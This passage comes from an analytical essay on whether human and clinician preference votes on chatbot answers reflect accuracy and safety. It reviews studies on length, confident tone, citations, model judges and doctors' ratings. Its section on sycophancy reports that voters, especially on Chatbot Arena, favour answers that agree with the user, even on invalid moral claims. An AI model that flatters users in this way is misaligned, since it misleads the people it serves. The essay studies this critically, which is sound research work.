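The main evidence that votes follow correctness is that the Berkeley students agreed with the crowd 73 to 83 percent of the time. But the battles were lopsided, so judges would often agree by chance. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2 percent of the crowd's votes against Llama-2-13B and 89.4 percent of one student's. Two judges who picked GPT-4-Turbo at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 75 percent of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The table shows the same calculation for every pair of judges in the data from Chiang and colleagues.

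| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Actual agreement | Expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and student 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and student 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Students 1 and 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and student 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and student 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Students 1 and 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

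Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd recognized the better model overall but showed almost no sign of knowing which individual answers the students would reject. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the crowd matched the students' votes about as well as the students matched each other's. The last column is approximate because it treats the win rates as shares of decisive votes. With only 160 battles, a difference of a few points means little.

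*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web before answering. Three experts re-judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since only the person who asked the question knows what they wanted.

The same project produced some evidence that voters respond to better information. It entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena in two versions, one with web search and one without, and switched off citations so that links wouldn't reveal which version had search. Over 544 battles, the two versions received similar numbers of votes, with 143 for the version with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. On simple factual questions, however, voters favoured the version with search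 by a margin unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.012).

Looking things up probably made those answers more accurate, but Miroyan and colleagues attribute the preference to precise dates, names and statistics, which voters can like without checking. Arena's July 2026 fact check found a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity and its accuracy. Votes therefore seem to contain a little information about accuracy, but the correlation is consistent with voters rewarding either accuracy or specific details.

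### Planted errors

Researchers can measure missed errors more directly by planting errors in the answers. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions that needed no special expertise. Some versions were correct, some contained false statements, and some had spelling or grammatical mistakes. Half were about 100 words long and half about 50. One of the answers with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

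The judges were 377 crowd workers in the United States, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and two language models. The graduates, whom Wu and Aji call experts, were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The table gives Elo ratings for five of the versions.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
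| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| No factual errors but bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated the longer answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which implies that the longer answers would win 58 percent of the time. Length alone doesn't explain this result. When both answers had about 100 words, the correct one led by only 66 points, so crowd workers would still choose the one with major errors about 41 percent of the time.

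The graduates did much better. Their votes put the short correct answers 137 points above the longer ones with major errors. At equal length, the correct answers would win 83 percent of their votes. But the graduates judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so the ratings based on their votes are imprecise.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, which helps to explain why the wrong answers did so well. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955. If the workers had noticed the errors and merely preferred longer text, they should have rated the correct answers clearly higher on accuracy. Most of them probably didn't notice the errors, even though the interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

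GPT-4 behaved differently. In its overall verdicts, it preferred longer answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, 1206 to 1096. When asked only about accuracy, it preferred the short correct answers, 1158 to 993. In its written explanations, it sometimes identified major errors but still chose the flawed answer because other qualities outweighed them.

The crowd workers hadn't asked the questions themselves, so they may have cared less about the answers than Chatbot Arena's users do. But the planted errors were often absurd, like the ten cups of coffee. Current models make fewer mistakes than these answers contained, and the mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot.

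### Confident wording

Telling people to look for errors doesn't remove the effect of tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 answers.

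| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet crowd workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The sample works out to at most about 60 answers per style, so the percentages could easily be off by several points, but the workers still reported fewer errors in the style that had more. Their only job was to find errors, so they missed these errors rather than noticing them and giving more weight to other qualities.

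Cautious answers scored better partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, which left less room for mistakes. Hosking and colleagues also left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had made much more common.

A separate group rated the overall quality of the same answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. The correlation doesn't show whether people like an assertive tone or hear good answers as assertive. In another test by the same researchers, on 900 answers, a refusal lowered the overall rating far more than a factual error did. One group had marked the errors and another had given the overall ratings, so the second group may have missed the errors or thought them minor. These were all ratings of single answers, not pairwise votes, but voters read such answers with less instruction and usually less time.

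People seem to dislike doubt more than they like emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" and hedges such as "I think it's" in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Annotators chose hedged answers 8 percent less often than emphatic ones and 9 percent less often than plain ones. They also chose plain answers 9 percent more often than emphatic ones.

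Plain statements probably do well because people already take them as certain. In a quiz on little-known capital cities, 25 people saw only the opening words of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the capital up. They relied on the answer nearly 90 percent of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and looked the capital up about 90 percent of the time when it was a hedge.

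A voter who marks down hedged answers may have good reason, because a hedge can be a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. On the multiple-choice questions in *Relying on the Unreliable*, models were right 53 percent of the time when they expressed certainty and 32 percent when they expressed doubt. People can also learn when to trust a model's confidence. When confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, players who saw the result after every question relied on 99 percent of the confident answers and about 1 percent of the hedged ones after 20 rounds.

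After a vote, Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names but not whether their answers were correct, so a user can keep trusting the same kind of confidently worded mistake for months.

The penalty for hedging is most harmful when doubt is the right response. If two models give wrong answers about a drug interaction, the answer marked as a guess is safer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a range of reward models on this kind of choice, and all of them significantly preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged one. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6 percent on average.

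Reward models learn from people's preferences, so these results are consistent with a dislike of hedging among those people. But training can exaggerate a small tendency, so the results don't measure how strong that dislike is. Findeis and colleagues found correlations in the same direction in Chatbot Arena's own votes, but they were small.

### Agreeing with the user

Voters may also favour an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

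No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the most influential. Truthfulness also helped. A model could therefore gain from both agreeing with users and being right, but the two conflict when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether people prefer a correction to a persuasive error. Crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why, and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. The test was hard because the persuasive answer was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The workers usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became more difficult. They were judging somebody else's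 belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered when an answer endorsed it. Their wrong choices therefore show how easily a good argument can hide an error, but are weak evidence about whether people like being agreed with.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the user had made a claim. The grader assessed whether the claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. It matched human labels about 92 percent of the time on simpler yes-or-no judgments.

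The winning answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8 percent, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the remaining 51.8 percent, the two answers did not differ in agreeableness. The table gives the corresponding gap for other kinds of claim and for two other datasets. Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries to study how their values differ.

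| Comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's data | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Claims with low stakes | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| Claims with high stakes | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

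Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often largest where agreement is appropriate, as when the user has a fact right. This is a fair objection to the claim that people simply vote for flattery, but it is less reassuring about Chatbot Arena, where the gap in favor of agreement was widest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. For example, a user who insists that it is fine to read a partner's private messages would be more likely to vote for the model that agrees. The gap on the site also doubled when more depended on the claim.

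These comparisons are raw, and the answers usually came from different models, so the more agreeable answer may sometimes have won because it was longer or came from a better model. Community Alignment shows almost no gap, which suggests that a preference for agreement depends on who votes and what the organisers ask them to do.

Most votes on moral claims can't be neatly sorted into those where the voter missed an error and those where the voter noticed it but preferred the response anyway. A voter who asks whether they treated a friend badly can't look up the answer, and they are a party to the dispute. Asking the same person to rate accuracy separately would probably not help.

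### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are another sign of reliability that people can see at once but need time to check. In Search Arena, answers with more citations won more votes. To test whether the cited pages' content mattered, Miroyan and colleagues split the answers from about 800 conversations into separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with its cited page.

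One Bradley-Terry regression included the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations, much as style control includes length. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a one-unit increase on the regression's normalised scale corresponds to 34 percent and 31 percent higher odds of winning, respectively. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

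Few users probably opened the links, and those who did may have given up before finding the relevant passage. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related topic, or to pages from which the model had inferred slightly too much. A lawyer would want to catch such citations, which takes more than a quick glance.

With the number of citations held fixed, answers that linked to technology sites, community blogs and social media received slightly more votes, and answers that linked to Wikipedia received slightly fewer. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events, which would make the voters' preference sensible. All of these results are correlations, so part of the effect could come from better models that happen to cite more pages.

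### Model judges

A model used as a judge in place of voters is fast and has more factual knowledge than most of them, but it may also pick up human weaknesses if it is trained to imitate human preferences. GPT-4 agreed with the Berkeley students 76 to 81 percent of the time, about as often as the crowd did.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They changed all of the top-scoring model's answers in one respect and measured how much its score fell.

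| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Sarcasm affected every sentence, while the factual change affected only one statement, for example by turning "always" into "never". A fair judge might well penalize an answer more for being unpleasant throughout than for one wrong statement. In medicine or law, though, one reversed statement can make the whole answer dangerous, and a 13 percent loss would hardly reflect that danger.

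Feuer and colleagues also had four model judges give separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, along with an overall verdict. Across the models they tested, the style verdict correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. A judge may rate an answer's style higher because it rates the answer higher overall, so the correlation doesn't prove that style determined the overall verdict.

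Tests with answer keys offer a better comparison. Feuer and colleagues measured three models on 19 existing tests before and after a round of training on pairwise preferences. The judge's score rose by 4.6, 8.1 and 22.8 points. The models' scores for knowledge of the world fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and their safety scores rose by 0.6, 0.4 and 5.0 points respectively. The judge's score alone would not have revealed the small loss of knowledge.

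Rankings based on human votes may track tests with known answers a little better than Arena-Hard-Auto does. Among eight leading models, Chatbot Arena's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, while Arena-Hard-Auto's had correlations of 0.40 and 0.51. But with only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.93, so these figures are very weak evidence of a difference.

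The models used as judges in these experiments are now old, and a current model with web access can check claims that GPT-4 could not. How a model is asked to judge may matter as much as how capable it is. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate requests, it ranked the answers largely by how serious their factual errors were. The same change made almost no difference to the crowd workers, who had not noticed the errors.

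## Doctors' votes compared with doctors' safety ratings

Doctors are more likely than ordinary users to know that ibuprofen is dangerous to take with warfarin, so their votes should be a better guide to safety than votes on Chatbot Arena. In several studies, doctors chose between medical answers. In a few of these, they also rated accuracy or harmlessness separately, so their votes can be compared with their ratings.

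### A vote for the chatbot

In December 2022, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues gave the newly released ChatGPT 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers (*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, 2023). Three health professionals compared each ChatGPT answer with the doctor's original reply, without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6 percent of 585 evaluations.

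The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. The doctors were answering strangers for free and had little reason to write at length. The chatbot's share of the votes fell to 62 percent against the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, so the difference in length probably explains part of the result.

Tone also seems to have affected the votes. One person had hit their head on a metal bar while running and asked whether to see a doctor. The doctor who replied listed the warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any of them appeared within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list in a longer and kinder reply. The three evaluators rated the doctor's information slightly higher for quality on average (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33), but they rated the chatbot far higher for empathy, and all of them voted for it.

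The evaluators, who also coauthored the study, considered accuracy only as part of the quality rating and the vote. The result therefore shows that health professionals preferred the chatbot's answers, but not whether those answers contained fewer errors.

Later studies of similar questions also favoured chatbots. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated a chatbot's replies as better and more empathetic. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers to health questions from Reddit on ten separate criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90 percent favourable ratings on nine criteria, while replies tagged as doctors' received at least 45 percent unfavourable ratings on nine. Chatbots' lead on forum questions therefore doesn't depend on combining all the criteria into one vote.

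### The opposite result

The drug information centre at Hannover Medical School answers other clinicians' questions about medicines, which usually concern a particular patient. Its doctors and pharmacists draft each reply, and a senior doctor approves it. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared 70 of these replies with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, the same generation of chatbot that Ayers and colleagues had tested. Three doctors chose the better answer to each question and marked whether each answer contained a factual error.

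| Evaluator's experience | Preferred the centre's reply | Found an error in the centre's reply | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| 23 years | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The three evaluators voted almost identically but disagreed considerably about errors. The most experienced one always preferred the centre's replies but found a mistake in about one in six of them. A system can therefore win every pairwise vote and still have a fairly high error rate.

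The comments show that evaluators sometimes counted an omission as an error. One reply from the centre, for example, didn't mention the raised risk of bleeding when a patient takes aspirin with tinzaparin, another drug that prevents clots. ChatGPT's worst mistakes were more basic, such as describing Actrapid, a form of insulin, as a painkiller.

The evaluators were again coauthors, and they recognised ChatGPT's writing in 209 of 210 cases, so a dislike of chatbots may have influenced their votes. But the separate reports of errors give a reason for the votes, which the forum study couldn't provide. ChatGPT lost even though its answers were more than twice as long as the centre's.

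Nearly the same chatbot won about four fifths of the votes against volunteers' short replies to the public, but almost none against carefully checked replies to other doctors. A medical win rate is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the competing answers and what the questions were.

### Reasons given on MedArena

MedArena works much like Chatbot Arena, except that only clinicians can vote and they ask their own questions. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 votes on 12 models between March and November 2025. The 357 voters were mostly doctors, and 62 percent of clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience. About a third of their questions were about medical facts or evidence, and most of the others were about treatments, individual cases, paperwork or how to explain something to a patient.

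The number of votes is too small to separate the leading models. In the main table, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led OpenAI's GPT-4o by 25 points, but each score had a margin of error of roughly 30 to 45 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro is second in the abstract but missing from the main table, apparently because it had too few votes.

Unlike Chatbot Arena, MedArena lets voters explain their choice. Voters gave reasons for only 153 votes (9.7 percent), and a language model sorted these reasons into categories. About a third concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Wu and colleagues write in the abstract that clinicians cited both depth and clarity more often than accuracy, but in the results accuracy is the second most common reason, ahead of clarity.

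The categories also overlap in ways that matter for safety. One clinician preferred an answer with more detailed instructions because it covered what to do if the patient had psoriasis. The language model classified this reason as depth and detail, but leaving out such an exception could harm someone. Other voters clearly checked facts. One noticed a reference that didn't exist, and another rejected both answers because each had misidentified the same brain cell. Voters who write a reason may be more careful than the 90 percent who don't, so the reasons are weak evidence about the typical vote.

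Half of the votes took 55 seconds or less, although the average was 2.5 minutes. The median winning answer had 4,386 characters and the median losing answer 3,804. Together that is about 1,300 words, or around five minutes of reading. Some clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but many probably skimmed. Wu and colleagues note that the clinicians still took much longer than Chatbot Arena's users, who they say typically take a few seconds.

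Clinicians also responded to formatting. One standard deviation more bold text multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.88, with the models' strength and the other style features held fixed. Between equally strong models, the answer with that much more bold text would win about 65 percent of votes. More lists lowered the odds by a third.

The coefficient for length was 0.118 and not statistically significant. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.07 to 0.32, which includes the 0.249 that LMSYS found on Chatbot Arena, so doctors may care about length as much as voters there do. Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't meaningfully affect how good a model seems once other factors are controlled for, but the interval is too wide to support so strong a claim.

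MedArena's scores with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96, so formatting does not determine most of its ranking. But this is little evidence of safety, because MedArena collects no separate ratings of accuracy or harm, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians could favor answers that are persuasive but wrong.

### Votes and ratings from the same clinicians

MOOVE collects both votes and ratings. Elhassan and colleagues analysed 26,804 votes and about 377,000 ratings from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The answers came from 13 models and covered 9,236 prompts, from one-line questions to full case descriptions. The clinicians didn't know which model had written which answer. On the scale from −2 to +2, a rating of −1 means an answer could mislead or leaves out something important, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading.

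They conclude that clinicians' preference is a poor proxy for safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues made a similar argument based on 18,685 votes in an earlier version of the study, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*.

The most direct test uses 5,168 votes by clinicians who had also rated both answers. Elhassan and colleagues report how often the preferred answer was rated lower than the other answer, and how often it was rated lower or the same. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

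| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

In 46.0 percent of votes, the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other. In 42.0 percent, the clinician had rated the two answers equally harmless, and in 4 percent they preferred the answer they had rated less harmless. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the 46.0 percent figure and describe these votes as carrying no positive safety signal. But the figure could not have been below 42 percent, because even a clinician who cared only about harmlessness would have had to choose between equally rated answers on some other ground.

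When their harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians voted for the answer they rated safer 93 percent of the time (54 of 58). When their accuracy ratings differed, they voted for the answer they rated more accurate 97 percent of the time. This suggests that when a clinician sees a difference in safety, a single vote is a good guide to which answer that clinician considers safer.

Two answers can tie on harmlessness even when both are unsafe. A pair counts as a tie whether both answers get +2 or both get −2, and the published percentages don't distinguish between these cases.

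The 93 percent may also be too high, because a clinician who has decided that one answer is better may rate it a little higher on everything. That would help explain why the four rows of the table look so similar. Ratings from a second clinician would be a stricter test, and they would probably match the votes less closely, because clinicians often disagree about harm. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), raters' agreement on whether an answer was accurate was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower on whether the answer was harmful (0.60) and how severe the harm was (0.37).

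Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, built a model judge to compare and rate answers to MOOVE's prompts in place of clinicians, and checked its judgments against those of 204 human raters. On harmlessness and fairness, the judge distinguished between answers less sharply than clinicians did, and the researchers consider it unsuitable for deciding whether a model meets those criteria well enough to be used. Replacing doctors with a model judge may therefore lose some of the safety information in doctors' votes.

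### Is completeness only a surface feature?

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from three kinds of information. The first was the ratings for accuracy and harmlessness, which they call the safety signal. The surface signal consisted of an answer's length and its ratings for clarity and completeness, and the behavioural signal of whether the answer refused or told the user to seek help. They measured the quality of the predictions with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

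pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood using the information) / (log-likelihood of guessing 50–50)

A pseudo-R² of 0 means that the information predicts votes no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that it predicts every vote with certainty. The last column of the table converts each value into the typical probability that the regression gave to the answer the clinician chose. This is the geometric mean of those probabilities, equal to 0.5^(1 − pseudo-R²).

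| Information used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, or telling the user to seek help | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The gap between safety ratings and surface features is small (73 versus 75 percent), and the two kinds of information overlap heavily, although one of the study's headings states that surface features outweigh safety. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.143. The other 0.408, more than half of the total, could come from either. An answer that is accurate and harmless also tends to be clear and complete, and the regression can't separate the effects of these qualities on the vote.

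The label "surface" is also doubtful for completeness, since omissions are one of the main ways medical answers cause harm. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on cases from real consultations between general doctors and specialists. Specialists had rated possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm they would do. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Omission was also the most common kind of harm in the eye-care study, accounting for 44.5 percent of the harmful answers from individual models.

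Leaving the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin out of a reply about back pain makes the reply both incomplete and unsafe. If completeness counted as part of safety, the safety ratings would probably predict the votes better than length and clarity would. Some of what clinicians mean by completeness may well be harmless extra detail, so counting the whole completeness rating as safety would overcorrect. But the published comparison doesn't show that doctors put presentation before safety.

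The same objection applies to the results for individual specialties. In surgery, the surface features accounted for 58 percent of the explained variation and the safety ratings for 42 percent. In urology, the split was 66 to 34. Elhassan and colleagues take this to confirm that expertise doesn't keep doctors from being swayed by fluent writing. It could equally mean that surgeons and urologists care a great deal about whether an answer is complete.

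Refusals and advice to seek help barely predicted the votes, but only a few percent of the answers contained either. Features that rare can't explain many votes, even if clinicians react strongly to them.

### Does the ranking follow the failure rates?

Individual votes mostly agree with the safety ratings, but the Bradley-Terry ranking built from those votes may not. The table lists, in order of preference, the 12 models for which Elhassan and colleagues give results. The scores are in log-odds, so a gap of 0.1 equals about 17 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. Electrocardiograms (ECGs) record the heart's electrical activity, and some models had to interpret them from images.

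| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
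| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The models' preference scores had almost no correlation with their rates of harmlessness failure (about −0.06, whether calculated from the values or from their ranks). The six most preferred models failed 12.6 percent of the time on average, and the other six 13.3 percent.

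The study's own figure gives much stronger correlations, −0.61 for the values and −0.64 for the ranks. A negative correlation between preference and failure would mean that doctors preferred the safer models, which is the opposite of the study's conclusion. The sign would reverse if the calculation used rank numbers, where 1 is the best, but the size would still be wrong. The thirteenth model, which is missing from the table, cannot explain the difference either. Even if it were both the least preferred and the most harmful, the rank correlation would reach only about −0.26.

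With so few models, the estimate of −0.06 is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, so the table is compatible with a ranking that follows safety fairly well or one that favours the more harmful models.

Other figures are also inconsistent. Elhassan and colleagues write that some of the most preferred models had negative average ratings for harmlessness, but the lowest average in their table is 0.58. In a separate analysis, they report harmlessness failures in 22 percent of ratings on shorter cases and 37 percent on longer ones, but no model in the table has a failure rate above 18 percent. An overall rate can't be higher than the highest model's rate, so the two analyses must have used different data or counted failures differently.

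One of their less prominent results supports preference voting. Models' preference scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.62 among shorter answers, but at 0.01 among longer ones. Doctors may find accuracy easier to judge in shorter answers. But the longer answers may also have come from harder cases, and the comparison again involves only about a dozen models.

### Different models, different cases

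Elhassan and colleagues warn that the models didn't all face the same cases, and the accuracy figures reflect this. The five models that had to interpret ECG images failed on accuracy between 26 and 42 percent of the time, while the other seven failed at most 18 percent of the time. Those five may be no worse than the others at answering ordinary medical questions.

Without them, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is 0.22. The sign changes, but the seven remaining models are too few for the correlation to mean much. Some models also have very few accuracy ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has no accuracy failures, but the confidence interval around its average rating extends to 2.32 on a scale with a maximum of 2.

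Failure rates varied even more between specialties than between models. Elhassan and colleagues called an answer dangerous if it failed on accuracy, harmlessness or both.

| Specialty | Answers | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology, ECG images | 1,226 | 24.4% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 31.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Diagnostics | 52 | 25.0% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
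| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An overall score shows none of this variation. A clinic that used one of these models for questions about contraception would rarely get a dangerous answer, but a cardiologist who showed it an ECG would almost always get one.

Failure rates are uncertain for specialties with few answers. General surgery had no failures in 41 answers, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. The questions also differed in difficulty, so a specialty can look safe because its doctors happened to ask simple ones. Questions averaged 16 words in endocrinology and 98 in intensive care. Within infectious diseases, the average harmlessness rating fell from 1.58 for questions of up to 57 words to −0.19 for questions of more than 114 words.

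### Nearly equal votes, unequal failure rates

Elhassan and colleagues note in their conclusion that the most preferred model, GPT-OSS, failed on harmlessness 10.8 percentage points more often than "a more conservative model" (18.0 percent against 7.2). That model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. This comparison is poor evidence that doctors reward unsafe models. The 0.09 gap between the two models' scores implies that GPT-OSS would win only about 52 percent of votes against Gemini, and their confidence intervals overlap. DeepSeek-Chat, which had the lowest failure rate of all, came third.

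This comparison is better evidence that preference scores leave out something important. Two models can be nearly tied in doctors' votes while one fails on harmlessness two and a half times as often as the other. Neither model had to read ECG images, so those can't explain the gap, but the two may have been given different written cases.

Average safety ratings also hide most of the gap. The difference in average harmlessness looks trivial, at 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A few excellent answers can offset a dangerous one in an average, as they can in a ranking, whereas a failure rate counts every answer below the threshold.

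A ranking can order models from the highest failure rate to the lowest even when clinicians always choose the less harmful of two answers. Suppose they toss a coin when both answers are harmful or both are safe. Models P and R are compared only on ECGs, where P fails 80 percent of the time and R 90 percent. Models R and Q are compared only on routine questions, where R fails 2 percent of the time and Q 5 percent. If failures are independent, P wins 55 percent of its votes against R, and R wins 51.5 percent against Q. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks P first and Q last, although P fails on 80 percent of its questions and Q on only 5 percent.

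P might also be the safest model on routine questions, but nobody has tested it on any. Giving every model the same cases would remove this distortion and make the ranking more informative, but it wouldn't show how often any model fails. Elhassan and colleagues could report failure rates only because clinicians in MOOVE had rated each answer separately. The team also used these ratings to build an adjusted ranking.

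## Lay people judging medical, legal, financial and counselling advice

Many people now ask chatbots for professional advice that they can't check themselves. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of US adults had used tools such as ChatGPT for health information or advice in the past year. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a survey of 4,000 US consumers in which 51 percent had used AI for financial advice or information.

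There is little direct evidence on how lay people vote on medical, legal, financial or counselling advice. The main studies in these fields measured ratings, trust or willingness to act, and none collected lay people's pairwise votes on answers that experts had also checked for errors. Ratings give a rough idea of how people would vote, but people who see two answers side by side may notice differences they would miss when rating one at a time.

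### Medicine

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from patients on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, also answer them. Four doctors judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56 percent as high accuracy and 44 percent as low. In the main experiment, 96 lay people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

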